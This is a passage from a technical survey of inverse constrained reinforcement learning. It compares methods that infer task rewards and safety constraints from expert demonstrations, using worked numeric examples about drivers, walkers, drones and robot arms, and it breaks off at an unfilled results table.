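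A learned cost function can also fail when the dynamics change. In a simplified version of one of their examples, visiting a cell costs 1 and the limit is 0.8, so a policy that always visits the cell breaks the limit. A learned cost of 0.85 also rules out this policy. But if the move into the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time in a new environment, the learned cost of always attempting it falls to 0.765, which is within the limit even though the true cost, 0.9, exceeds it.

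The example assumes that the expert never randomises. An expert that did could enter the cell on 80 per cent of trips and meet the limit exactly. Yue and colleagues' theory of ICRL with soft constraints excludes such experts.

### When the expert has to randomise

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, raise two objections that concern experts who randomise. For ordinary IRL, they prove (Proposition 1) that in some CMDPs, every reward IRL could infer from an optimal expert has optimal policies that break the constraints.

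The proof uses a single choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂. One constraint limits a₁ to half of all choices, and another limits a₂ to half, so the only permitted policy chooses each action with equal probability. This policy is optimal only if the corrected reward is the same for both actions. But then always choosing a₁ is also optimal, and it breaks the first limit. The driver with the energy limit has the same problem, because the motorway and the back road are equally good at the correct penalty.

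Proposition 1 concerns only some of the optimal policies. The expert's policy is also optimal, and an entropy bonus is enough to select it, because a learner with a bonus for randomness chooses each action half the time when both have equal rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's uniqueness result implies that a corrected reward can reproduce a constrained maximum-entropy expert exactly.

A single corrected reward only works if the learner is as random as the expert. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-action example, corrected rewards of 0 and 1.10 lead the learner to choose a₂ 75 per cent of the time, which is exactly the limit. Making the learner twice as sensitive to reward raises the share to 90 per cent, and turning off its randomness at deployment raises it to 100 per cent. Hard constraints avoid this problem because deleting the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which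 always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Proposition 2 concerns two experts who share constraints but have different rewards. Lindner and colleagues show that there may be no single penalty that, when added to each expert's reward, makes both experts optimal, even if the learner knows both rewards. Their example uses the same two actions and limits, so both experts have to choose each action with probability 1/2.

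| | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Penalty needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal on both actions |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | Larger by 1 on a₂ |

No penalty can satisfy both rows. An entropy bonus does not help, because even a maximum-entropy learner chooses each action half the time only if the corrected rewards are equal. Proposition 2 therefore applies more broadly than Proposition 1.

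The proof relies on an extreme case that permits only one policy, but the problem also arises with a single, looser limit. Suppose a second driver has the same energy limit but earns 9 on the motorway, where the first earns 7. Both earn 3 on the back road. The first driver tosses a coin only if the motorway's penalty exceeds the back road's by 4, while the second needs a difference of 6. A shared energy limit explains both drivers, with a multiplier of 2 for the first and 3 for the second, but a shared penalty can't because it has only one multiplier.

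Hard constraints are again an exception, because a large enough penalty on the forbidden actions can make several experts optimal at once if their rewards are bounded and each has a safe alternative. For soft constraints, Proposition 2 also applies to transfer, since a second expert with a different reward is equivalent to one expert with a new task. In the two-action example, if a new task adds 2 to the reward of a₂, a maximum-entropy learner with the old correction chooses a₂ about 96 per cent of the time, despite the limit of 75 per cent. Lindner and colleagues suspect that this is also why learned penalties led to many more violations in their driving simulation after the reward changed.

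### Using a correction as a constraint

A corrected reward is enough if the learner will do the same task in the same environment, and either the constraint is hard or the learner randomises as the expert does. In that setting, the corrected reward has the advantage of simpler training. If the task reward will change, even by a constant factor, the learner needs a separate constraint whose multiplier it can adjust.

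Reward correction can also supply a separate constraint. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the function they learn equals a constraint's cost up to a positive factor, so one can train it as a penalty and later enforce it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each task. In the three-route example, the correction of −8 becomes a cost of 8 on route A with a threshold of zero. When the new task raises A's reward to 13, a multiplier of 1 leaves A with a score of 5, but a multiplier of 2 reduces it to −3. The learner can keep raising the multiplier until it stops taking A.

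This answers much of Yue and colleagues' objection, which applies to a correction that keeps its original size. But Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments use only the original tasks, so they do not show how well the conversion works in practice. The conversion also requires knowing the original task reward, because the −5 that ordinary IRL returns for route A combines the reward and the penalty.

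## Learning a reward and a constraint together from complete demonstrations

When the task reward is unknown, a learner can try to infer it from the same demonstrations as the constraint. In *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, Liu and Zhu (2022) proposed a method that fits one reward function and one cost function to complete demonstrations. They developed it further in *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (2023) and *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

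All three papers split the search into two nested levels, but in different orders. In the 2022 paper, the outer level chooses the cost, and the inner level finds the reward weights and the multiplier λ for that cost. The two later papers put the reward in the outer level and the cost in the inner one. This order allows the reward to be a neural network, while the 2022 method needs both the reward and the cost to be weighted sums of features.

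### The two objectives

Both levels use the same model of the expert, which Liu and Zhu call the constrained soft Bellman policy. For a reward r and a cost c, it chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions.

Q is the value of taking an action and then following the policy, and V is the value of a state. Both include an entropy bonus. The cost c already includes the multiplier, so this is the maximum-entropy policy for the penalised reward, and no threshold appears in it.

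Let θ be the parameters of the reward and ω those of the cost. The upper level looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, so it minimises the negative log-likelihood

L(θ, ω*(θ)), where L(θ, ω) = −(average over demonstrations of Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)).

Here ω*(θ) is the cost that the lower level returns for the reward θ. The lower level finds it by minimising

G(ω; θ) = max over π of [H(π) + J_r(π) − J_c(π)] + J_c(π_E).

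Here H(π) is the policy's entropy. As in ICRL with a known reward, the lower level raises the cost of what the best policy does, and the last term penalizes raising the cost of what the expert does.

Liu and Zhu derive G from a constrained problem in which the learner must match the expert's expected total of each cost feature. The weights ω are the problem's Lagrange multipliers, one per feature. Because these constraints are equalities rather than upper bounds, a weight can be negative and act as a bonus.

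### One round of updates

In the three-route example, suppose the observer does not know the driver's rewards but believes that they are proportional to 3, 2 and 1. The reward of each route is then θ times its number. The observer also allows for a cost ω on route A. The true answer is θ = 1 and a rule against A. Starting from θ = 0.5 and ω = 0, one round goes as follows:

1. **Predict.** Under the current reward and cost, the learner takes A, B and C on 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 per cent of trips.
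2. **Adjust the cost.** The gradient of G is the expert's total of the cost feature minus the learner's, or 0 − 0.506. The learner therefore raises ω and recomputes its policy until it hardly ever takes A. At ω = 8, the shares are 0.03, 62.2 and 37.7 per cent.
3. **Adjust the reward.** The gradient of L with respect to θ is the learner's average of the reward feature minus the expert's, or 1.623 − 1.73 = −0.107. A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.607.

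Repeating these steps brings θ close to 1, where the learner takes B and C in the observed ratio of 73 to 27. The cost never converges, because the log contains no trips along A, so a higher ω always improves the fit slightly. In practice, the learner stops after a fixed number of steps.

Step 2 is slow in large problems. The 2023 method is meant for demonstrations that keep arriving, so it updates the cost and the reward only once each before moving on to new data. In Liu and Zhu's tests, a version that solved the lower level each time took 7.5 times as long per iteration on a grid and nearly 10 times as long with simulated drones.

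### One constraint for each reward

Liu and colleagues note that this formulation does not resolve the usual ambiguity between reward and constraint. They present linear parameterisation as the remedy because it makes the lower-level problem strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so each reward has at most one matching cost. Liu and Zhu state this result in the 2023 paper and keep the cost linear because a non-linear cost can make the problem ill-defined. In the 2022 paper, each cost function instead has a unique set of reward weights and a unique λ.

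Linearity alone guarantees only that G is convex. G is strictly convex only if every change in the feature weights changes behaviour. If the driver with two roads had one cost feature for each road, adding 1 to both weights would not change the driver's choices, so the minimum would not be unique.

Even a unique cost for each reward does not tell the learner which reward is right. Suppose the observer knows that the motorway uses 4 units of energy and the back road 2. The observer does not know the price ω of a unit of energy, or how much more reward θ the motorway earns. The driver takes each road half the time, so the two penalised rewards must be equal:

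θ − 4ω = −2ω, or ω = θ/2.

The true values are θ = 4 and ω = 2, but θ = 6 and ω = 3 fit exactly as well, and so do θ = 0 and ω = 0, which mean that the driver has no preference and no limit. If the search starts at θ = 6, the lower level finds ω = 3, the only cost that matches that reward. The learner then behaves just like the driver, so the gradient for θ is zero and the search stops with θ still at 6.

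The error matters once the task changes. If the city introduces a motorway toll that reduces the reward by 5, the real driver switches to the back road, because the motorway now earns 1 less than the back road. With θ = 6, the learned reward is still 1 higher for the motorway, so the learner keeps using it as often as the energy limit allows.

The two levels do not help with this problem, because both improve the same likelihood. For any given reward, L equals G minus the expert's expected total reward, which does not depend on the cost. The cost that minimises G therefore also makes the demonstrations most likely. Liu and Zhu confirm this in the appendix to the 2024 paper by showing that L and G have the same gradient with respect to ω. The whole procedure searches for the reward and cost that make the demonstrations most likely, and that likelihood depends only on r − c.

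The method found the right reward in the three-route example because of the choice of features. The cost applied only to A, so the ratio of B to C was enough to determine θ. If the observer had given each route its own reward weight, a low reward for A would have fit the log just as well as a high cost would.

### What the theorems guarantee

None of the three papers proves that the method finds the true reward or the true constraint. "Distributed" in the 2022 paper's title means that several learners each hold some of the demonstrations and cannot share them, for reasons such as privacy, so they exchange parameter estimates instead. The first of the two results in the paper's theorem is that the learners' cost weights eventually agree.

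The second statement is that these weights end up near a stationary point, where no small permitted change would improve the likelihood to first order. The likelihood is not a concave function of the cost weights, so such a point may not be the best one. The theorem bounds how far the weights can be from stationary by a quantity proportional to 1/√(ln K), where K is the number of inner steps. Halving the bound therefore means raising K to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

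The 2023 paper proves more about behaviour. Its experts obey hard constraints, so their true cost is zero. As demonstrations arrive, the average squared cost of the learned policies, measured with the expert's true cost function, shrinks towards zero. If the reward is linear, so does the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's true total reward. These guarantees are useful for a learner that stays in the same environment, but they do not require it to learn the right reward or cost, because matching the expert's feature expectations is enough. The same is true in the two-road example, although its energy limit is soft and the guarantee of a cost near zero does not apply. A learner with θ = 6 and ω = 3 has the wrong reward and the wrong energy penalty, yet on average it earns as much reward as the driver and uses as much energy.

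### Tests with several experts

The main 2022 experiment used the 9-by-9 grid of Scobee and Sastry with three experts, who had to reach separate goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Each move failed 20 per cent of the time. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations. Liu and Zhu compared them with a single learner that had all 100 demonstrations and with two greedy searches that had the same 100 and were also given the true reward. The table gives false constraints as a share of the constraints each method learned, and missed constraints as a share of the true ones.

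| Method | Knows the reward | Total reward | False constraints | Missed constraints | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 2,003 | – | – | 0% |
| Two-level method, four learners | No | 1,873 to 1,891 | 0% | 18% | 1.0 to 2.0% |
| Two-level method, one learner | No | 1,885 | 0% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Greedy search | Yes | 1,162 | 18% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Greedy search with causal entropy | Yes | 1,777 | 9% | 12% | 5.7% |

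These figures measure imitation and constraint recovery, and the two-level method did well on both. The constraints it missed were on actions that the experts would rarely have taken anyway. The comparison does not show that learning the reward is better than knowing it, because the methods also search for constraints differently, and the first greedy search assumes that moves never fail.

The learned reward was much less accurate than the learned behaviour. The distance between the learned and true reward weights was about 0.75 times the size of the true weights, compared with 1 for a reward of zero everywhere. Some of this error may come from scale, because weights in the right proportions but a quarter of the right size would also score 0.75. The experts always acted optimally, and optimal actions do not show how large the rewards are. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for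 guaranteed transfer is that the learned reward is correct up to a constant, and this reward did not meet it.

In a second test, people steered two simulated drones past obstacles to doors in opposite corners, and two learners received nine recorded pairs of flights between them. The policies learned with Liu and Zhu's method reached the doors without a collision 97 per cent of the time. A greedy search for constraints succeeded 84 per cent of the time using the reward that their method had learned, so their way of finding constraints worked better with the same reward.

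In the 2023 experiments, two patrollers swapped positions on a grid while two evaders tried to learn their behaviour. After 40 demonstrations, the learned policies succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of the learned constraints were false, and the method missed about 1 per cent of the true ones. Liu and Zhu attribute the false constraints to a mismatch between the patrollers, who always took the best route, and the constrained soft Bellman policy, which gives every action some probability and so often visited cells the patrollers never entered. The learner corrected this by making those cells costly. A learned cost can therefore reflect an expert's consistency as well as an actual rule.

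The 2023 paper also reports another drone experiment, which included a version of Anwar and colleagues' method that received a reward in advance. This version had collisions in 1.3 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 to 3 per cent for the learners that had to infer the reward, but the difference is small relative to the spread of the results. All of these tests kept the task and the environment the same, so they do not show whether the learned constraints would work with a new reward.

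### Few demonstrations for each task

The 2024 paper deals with experts who perform many related tasks, such as flying a drone around obstacles in different places. With only one demonstration of a new task, a learner that starts from nothing has little to go on. Liu and Zhu therefore use meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters from which a learner can adapt quickly. Training repeats three steps:

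1. For each of several training tasks, adapt the shared starting reward and cost to a small set of demonstrations.
2. Measure how well the adapted pair predicts a larger set of demonstrations from the same task.
3. Change the shared starting parameters to improve these predictions on average.

The reward and the cost adapt in different ways. The reward takes one gradient step from its starting parameters θ. The cost then solves the lower-level problem with an added term that keeps its new parameters η close to the starting parameters ω:

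minimise over η: G(η; θ′) + (ρ/2)‖η − ω‖²,

where θ′ is the adapted reward and ρ sets how strongly the starting point holds the cost back. A new task goes through the same adaptation, using its own few demonstrations.

The added term replaces the linearity assumption, because a large enough ρ makes the lower-level problem strictly convex even when the cost is a neural network. But the proofs require ρ to exceed an upper bound on the curvature of G, which can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cost of a step changes by at most 1 for each unit change in its parameters. Then ρ must exceed 400, which limits adaptation to changing the cost of any step by less than 0.05. This is probably too little to mark an obstacle in a new place, so useful adaptation may need a smaller ρ than the proofs allow.

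Within these limits, Liu and Zhu prove that training approaches a stationary point, and they bound the error on a new task. The bound grows with the difference between tasks, which they measure by how often the experts visit each state and take each action there. They avoid comparing the rewards and costs directly because different functions can describe the same task. For linear rewards and costs, another theorem bounds the gaps in true reward and true cost between the adapted policy and the new expert, but it again doesn't guarantee that the learned functions match the true ones.

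The experiments covered drone navigation and three simulated robots. The robots had to hold a target speed while respecting a limit on an angle or a height, and both the speed and the limit varied between tasks. There were 50 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with a single demonstration for each test task. Liu and Zhu compared the method with three alternatives:

- the two-level method, starting from nothing
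- the same method, starting from one reward and one cost fitted to all the training tasks together
- a meta-learning method that learns only a reward

The table gives the success rate for the drone and the total reward for the robots, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | Meta-learned reward and cost | From nothing | Pooled start | Meta-learned reward only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
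| Drone | 96% (2%) | 62% (16%) | 71% (11%) | 45% (33%) | 100% (0%) |
| Swimmer | 323 (4%) | 76 (22%) | 199 (16%) | 114 (35%) | 376 (0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 229 (3%) | 61 (28%) | 157 (20%) | 108 (31%) | 264 (0%) |
| Walker | 712 (0%) | 145 (26%) | 312 (22%) | 166 (42%) | 752 (0%) |

The new method came close to the expert on every task after one demonstration. However, it had first trained on about 2,550 demonstrations for the drone (51 per training task) and 3,250 for the robots (65 per training task).

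Liu and Zhu attribute the reward-only method's high violation rates to the difficulty of capturing both a reward and constraints in a single reward function. But their own policy depends only on r − c, which a single, sufficiently flexible network could represent. The reward-only method adapts by taking one or a few gradient steps, while the new method also solves an optimisation problem for the cost. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from more thorough adaptation rather than from a separate constraint.

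These experiments test whether a learner can imitate an expert on a new task after seeing that expert once. They do not compare the learned constraints with the true ones or combine a learned constraint with a different reward. A learner that split r − c incorrectly into the reward r and the constraint c could therefore score just as well.

### Learning by interacting

In all three papers, the learner only watches the expert. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-level structure to a learner that acts alongside the expert. In one example, a robot opens doors for a person in a maze and must work out where the person wants to go. The lower level infers the expert's reward from their interactions. The upper level adjusts a model of the learner's own reward so that the resulting behaviour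 earns as much reward as possible. The learner can observe its own rewards but not the expert's, and the method does not learn a constraint.

Interaction could still help separate a reward from a constraint, because the expert faces different conditions whenever the learner changes its behaviour. These conditions are similar to the two environments in Cao and colleagues' result. Mao and colleagues penalise large reward weights, which favours simpler rewards among those that fit, but they do not use the variation in conditions to identify the reward.

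## Separating task goals from constraints by restricting the reward

Liu and Zhu's method learned the three-route driver's reward correctly largely because the chosen features restricted the cost to route A. Two methods from robotics make this kind of choice deliberately, allowing the reward only a simple form, such as a bonus for reaching a goal, and attributing whatever that form cannot explain to a constraint. If a driver earns reward only for arriving, for example, a long detour must be due to something else. This is stricter than linear parameterisation, which still lets the reward and the cost use the same features.

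### A goal and a constraint for each segment

Some rules apply only during part of a task. A robot arm that passes a clamp along a pipe can turn the clamp freely on the way to the pipe, but must keep the two aligned once it gets there. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy et al., 2020) therefore divides a single demonstration into segments and infers a goal and a local constraint for each. The segmentation comes from *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012), which uses it because explaining a few steps requires a much simpler reward than explaining a whole demonstration.

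In segment j, the reward is 1 at a goal state gⱼ and 0 everywhere else. The constraint Cⱼ keeps certain features within a band, |f − f̂| ≤ ζ, where f̂ is the feature's average over the segment and ζ is a tolerance the researchers tune. One such feature is the clamp's distance from the pipe's centreline. The method deletes every move that would leave a band, so the constraints are hard.

Let zᵢ be the segment that step i belongs to. The method looks for the goals, constraints and segments with the highest posterior probability given the demonstration D:

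P(g, C, z | D) ∝ P(z) × ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ, Cⱼ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, goal and constraint of segment zᵢ).

The last factor is the probability of the expert's actions given the goals and constraints. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the highest expected reward the expert can still earn after that action without leaving the bands. As before, β describes how reliably the expert pursues reward.

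The first factor, P(z), is a Dirichlet process prior, which controls the number of segments without setting an upper limit. In a demonstration of N steps, a step joins a segment that already contains m of the other steps with prior probability m/(N − 1 + η), and starts a new segment with probability η/(N − 1 + η). If N = 100 and η = 1, a segment with 60 of the other steps has a prior probability of 0.60 and a new segment has 0.01. A new segment therefore has to explain the step much better than the existing ones do. The user doesn't choose the number of segments but influences it through η. In the clamp task, raising η from 0.001 to 10 increased the number of inferred goals from 2 to 8.

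There are too many combinations to check them all, so the method uses Gibbs sampling, which alternates between two random updates:

1. Reassign each step to a segment, given the current goals and constraints.
2. Draw a new goal and constraint for each segment, given its steps. The goal must be a state that the expert visited in that segment.

After many rounds, the method keeps the combination that came up most often.

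### Why a goal-only reward helps

With discounting, a reward for reaching the goal makes the expert prefer the quickest route. That reward alone can't explain a wide curve around an obstacle, so either a constraint keeps the expert at that distance or the expert is visiting a series of intermediate goals along the curve. The prior favours few segments, so a single goal with a constraint is the preferred explanation if it fits about as well as the series of goals.

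Even with the restricted reward, the method can constrain features that don't matter. As with other constraints, limiting a feature to a range that the demonstration never leaves usually makes the expert's actions more probable. To save computation, Park and colleagues also either constrain every feature that stayed steady during a segment or constrain none. If height was a feature and the arm happened to move at a constant height, the method could forbid all other heights. A single demonstration can't show that the constant height was accidental. The researchers reduce this risk by using features that don't depend on absolute position, such as distances and angles relative to nearby objects.

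### Tests on new pipes

Park and colleagues first tested the method in two-dimensional navigation, where an agent had to keep a certain distance from walls. They trained it on one passage and tested it on 1,000 randomly shaped wavy passages. The agent's paths were closer to the intended ones than those of the 2012 method, which has goals but no constraints. This was true whether the 2012 method used 2 goals or 16.

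The clamp task was harder. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe, then planned paths from 100 random starting poses on each of four pipes. The table shows the number of successes. Where there are two numbers, they come from different values of η.

| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
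| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Segments with goals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Segments with goals and constraints | 100 | 100 | 97 and 98 | 95 and 98 |

Goals alone failed on every bent pipe, even when their number rose from 3 to 17. A list of points along a straight pipe doesn't help on a curved one, but a rule to stay aligned with the pipe applies to both. The features included the clamp's alignment and orientation relative to the pipe, so the method started with what it needed to express this rule. The tests also changed the shape of the pipe but not the task, and they measured success rather than the accuracy of the constraints.

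*Multi-Level Task Learning Based on Intention and Constraint Inference* (Willibald and Lee, 2022) extended the approach by arranging the segments in a graph of skills, from which a robot can choose while it works. Willibald and Lee (2025) applied similar ideas to tasks in which the robot must also control how hard it pushes, and learned these tasks from demonstrations on the real robot.

### A task part and a residual

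Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do without segments. Their method, transferable constraint learning, writes the expert's total reward as a sum,

r_total = r_task + r_res.

The task part r_task can depend only on a few features the user chooses, such as the distance to the goal. The residual r_res can depend on anything, and the method treats its negative as the cost, c = −r_res.

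Learning uses two objectives. The first is the usual objective of maximum-entropy IRL:

J_IRL = E_D[r_total] − E_π[r_total] − H(π).

The learner's policy π makes this as small as possible, while the total reward makes it as large as possible. The second objective chooses how to split the total reward:

J_RD = E_s[KL(π_task(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))].

Here π_task is the policy that pursues only the task part, and the average is over the states that π visits. The method chooses the task part that minimises this divergence, so that the task part explains as much of the behaviour as its features allow, and the residual is whatever remains.

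The second objective is necessary because J_IRL depends only on the sum of the two parts. Without it, the task part could be zero and the residual could contain the entire reward, including the reward for reaching the goal. A robot that reused this residual as a constraint in a new task would still be drawn to the old goal. On their project page, Jang and colleagues describe leftover task reward as a major cause of inaccurate constraints.

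For a new task, the user supplies a new reward r_new and the robot solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of E_π[r_new − λ(c − ε)].

The threshold ε is the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations, so the learned constraint permits every step the expert took.

Computing π_task exactly would require solving a separate decision problem for each candidate task part. Jang and colleagues instead estimate how much task reward each action would earn if the agent followed the total policy π afterwards. This is faster, but because π already respects the constraint, the comparison shows what an agent would do if it were free of the constraint for only one step.

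### Tests with new objects and surfaces

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In each, the hidden constraint concerned something the task features did not describe.

| Task | Task features | Hidden constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an object on a tray | Positions of the tray and the goal | Tilt the object by at most 15° |
| Follow a wall | Distance to the goal | Keep a certain distance from the wall |
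| Wipe a curved surface | Distance to the goal | Press with at least a minimum force |

The tray task had 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Its 6,000 test environments included two new objects, and half of the environments had random start and goal positions. The other two tasks each had 100 test environments with randomly curved surfaces. The baselines included Anwar and colleagues' classifier, which received a task reward in advance, and a method based on Park and colleagues' feature bands.

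Transferable constraint learning had the lowest violation rate in all the new environments. On the tray task, it succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of runs, and with the new objects its lead over the classifier, the next best method, reached 72 per cent. The classifier and the feature bands did about as well or slightly worse when the start and goal positions resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with the new objects. A separate test on a simple reaching task compared the learned costs with the true ones. The residual had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the baselines' constraints were strongly correlated with it.

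Surprisingly, a method without a known reward beat one that was given a reward. The methods also train their constraints differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decomposition. But it does show that a learned constraint can encode the task even when the method is given the task reward.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm for two hours on 16 demonstrations with the bar. The arm then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far, although they report no success rate.

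A learned constraint may not transfer when the dynamics change. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference tends to recover both the failures themselves and the states from which failure is unavoidable. If a bar tilted at 10° is already falling too fast to save, a careful expert avoids that state, so the learner forbids it. An object with a different shape might be recoverable from the same state, or impossible to save from one that was safe for the bar. The paper suggests learning a separate constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only what all of them forbid. Jang and colleagues learned from one object, so their success with two others may depend on how similar the objects were.

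### The muddy path

The experts in these simulations earned rewards that depended only on the chosen task features, so everything else in their behaviour came from constraints. Real experts also have preferences, and the user may not know which ones to include among the task features.

In an invented example, a walker can visit a village or a viewpoint, and can reach either by a dry path or a muddy one. The walker values the village at 3 and dislikes mud by 4, but no rule forbids the muddy paths. An observer's only task feature is whether the walker goes to the village. Given enough trips, the decomposition works as intended:

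| Trip | Walker's reward | Share of trips | Task part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village, dry path | 3 | 93.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Village, muddy path | −1 | 1.7% | 3 | −4 |
| Viewpoint, dry path | 0 | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Viewpoint, muddy path | −4 | 0.1% | 0 | −4 |

The numbers are right, but the method misclassifies a dislike of mud as a constraint because mud is not among the task features. More data would not fix this, because a soft limit on muddy trips with a penalty of 4 would produce exactly the same shares.

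Suppose a new task offers 10 for reaching a hut that only a muddy path serves, or 3 for reaching the village by the dry path. The walker would value the hut at 10 − 4 = 6 and choose it on 95 per cent of trips. The learner treats the walker's moderate dislike of mud as either an absolute ban or no cost at all, depending on the threshold, which is the highest cost in the demonstrations. A log of 30 trips has a 58 per cent chance of containing no muddy trip, which sets the threshold to 0, and the learner then never goes to the hut, however large the reward. If the log contains even one muddy trip, the threshold is 4 and the constraint no longer forbids anything. The learner then goes to the hut almost every time, and when both paths lead to the same place it has no preference between them.

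Park and colleagues' method would make a similar mistake. If the amount of mud were one of its features, it would stay at zero along the dry path, and the method could forbid all mud. Without that feature, the method might attribute the detour to an intermediate goal on the dry path. The learner would then go out of its way to visit that spot even after the mud had dried.

### Penalty or constraint

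During learning, the residual acts as a penalty because it enters the total reward with a fixed weight of 1. It becomes a constraint only when the user adds a threshold and lets λ adjust to the new task. This matters because a fixed penalty can be too small when the task reward is larger. For the walker, however, the fixed penalty would have been correct, because adding −4 for mud to the new task reward gives 6 for the hut and 3 for the village, which match the walker's own values.

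How a residual should be reused therefore depends on whether it came from a taste or a rule, and the decomposition cannot determine which. Someone who knows that walkers often dislike mud can add mud to the task features, but this requires outside knowledge of what experts want.

Even when used as a constraint, the residual may restrict behavior less than it appears to. Jang and colleagues want every step to have a cost of at most ε, but their objective for new tasks limits only the average cost, so low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one. The threshold is also poorly suited to soft constraints, because an expert under a soft constraint sometimes takes high-cost steps on purpose, and the highest of those costs becomes the limit for every step.

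In some cases, the expert's constraint is not worth reusing. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers demonstrators who can use only some of the robot's actions, such as a person with a limited set of controls. The learner again assumes that the task is to reach a goal, so it can learn the reward without treating the demonstrator's actions as ideal. The robot then ignores the behaviour that the goal does not explain, rather than keeping it as a constraint, and looks for a better route using its full range of actions.

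### When the task part absorbs the constraint

The opposite error occurs when the task features can express the constraint. Suppose a walker prefers short walks, with a reward of −1 per kilometre, and can reach a village by a 1 km or a 2 km path. A soft limit protects the ground by allowing the short path on at most 4.7 per cent of trips. This limit corresponds to a penalty of 4 on the short path, so the penalised rewards are −5 for the short path and −2 for the long one.

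If distance is the only task feature, a task part of +3 per kilometre reproduces the walker's choices exactly. The walker's behaviour is then attributed to a preference for long walks, and the residual is zero. When the user replaces the task part with the correct reward of −1 per kilometre, no constraint remains, and the learner takes the short path on 73 per cent of trips, far above the limit. Making the task part explain as much as possible kept the old goal out of the constraint earlier, but here it causes the task part to absorb the constraint.

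Restricting the sign of the reward prevents this error. If distance can only lower the reward, the best task part is zero and the whole difference of 3 stays in the residual. Jang and colleagues use a restriction of this kind, with a task reward that is either positive in only a few states and zero elsewhere, or highest at the goal. Without this restriction, their tray task could have the same problem, because a function of the tray's position could express a ban on part of the track.

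A learner that scores higher than the expert may have lost a constraint in this way. *ILCL* (2025), which deals with rules about the order of events, interprets such scores as a sign that the learner is pursuing the goal with too little constraint. In its wiping task, one IRL baseline had the opposite problem. Its violation rate of 21 per cent was lower than the other baselines', but its learned task reward was too weak for it to do the job well. Jang and colleagues' residual depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express a rule about order, such as "wipe the left side before the right", unless the state records what the robot has already wiped.

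## Shared constraints from experts with different goals

A walker who dislikes mud and a walker who obeys a rule against it take the same paths, so an observer can't tell which one a walker is by watching more of that walker's trips. Watching other walkers can help, because people differ in their destinations and dislikes, while a rule applies to everyone. If walkers with different goals all avoid the muddy paths, a rule is a more likely explanation than that they all happen to dislike mud.

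### Why variety helps

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rule forbids the muddy paths. Without a rule, one walker in five would avoid the mud anyway. The observer then sees several walkers avoid the muddy paths, though each has a good reason to take one.

| Walkers who avoided the mud | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |
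| 5 | 99.7% |

The calculation assumes that the walkers' tastes are independent. If the observer allows a 5 per cent chance that everyone would avoid mud even without a rule, the probability of a rule never rises above 69 per cent, however many walkers stay away. As with a single expert, a walker who avoids the mud provides evidence of a rule only if that walker had a reason to go there.

Differences in the experts' goals also prevent false constraints. Walkers with different destinations together cover more ground, and an observer can rule out a constraint anywhere one of them has walked.

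### One constraint for many known tasks

Both effects are at work in the method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their example is a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task k has its own reward rₖ, which the learner knows, and its own expert. All tasks share the same environment and the same cost function c. With πₖ for the learner's policy on task k and π_E,k for the expert's, the learner solves

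max over c, min over all πₖ, max over all λₖ > 0 of Σₖ [J(π_E,k, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)].

The method of Kim and colleagues gives every task its own multiplier λₖ. As they point out, it is therefore unaffected by Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues, which rules out a single penalty for all experts.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, find the policy that earns the most of that task's reward under the current constraint.
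2. Pool the states that these policies visit, and pool the states that the experts visit. Change the cost function to separate the two pools as well as possible, while keeping every expert within the constraint.

Step 2 has the usual tendency to forbid everything the expert did not do when there is only one task. With ten tasks, forbidding a state improves the separation only if the learner visits it more often than the ten experts do.

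Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze laid out on a 10-by-10 grid. Walls filled 36 cells, and the robot could walk through them at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals, all in the rightmost column. Every version of the method found all 36 wall cells, but most also marked open cells as walls.

| How the constraint was learned | Open cells marked as walls (of 64) | Goals marked as walls (of 10) |
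|---|---|---|
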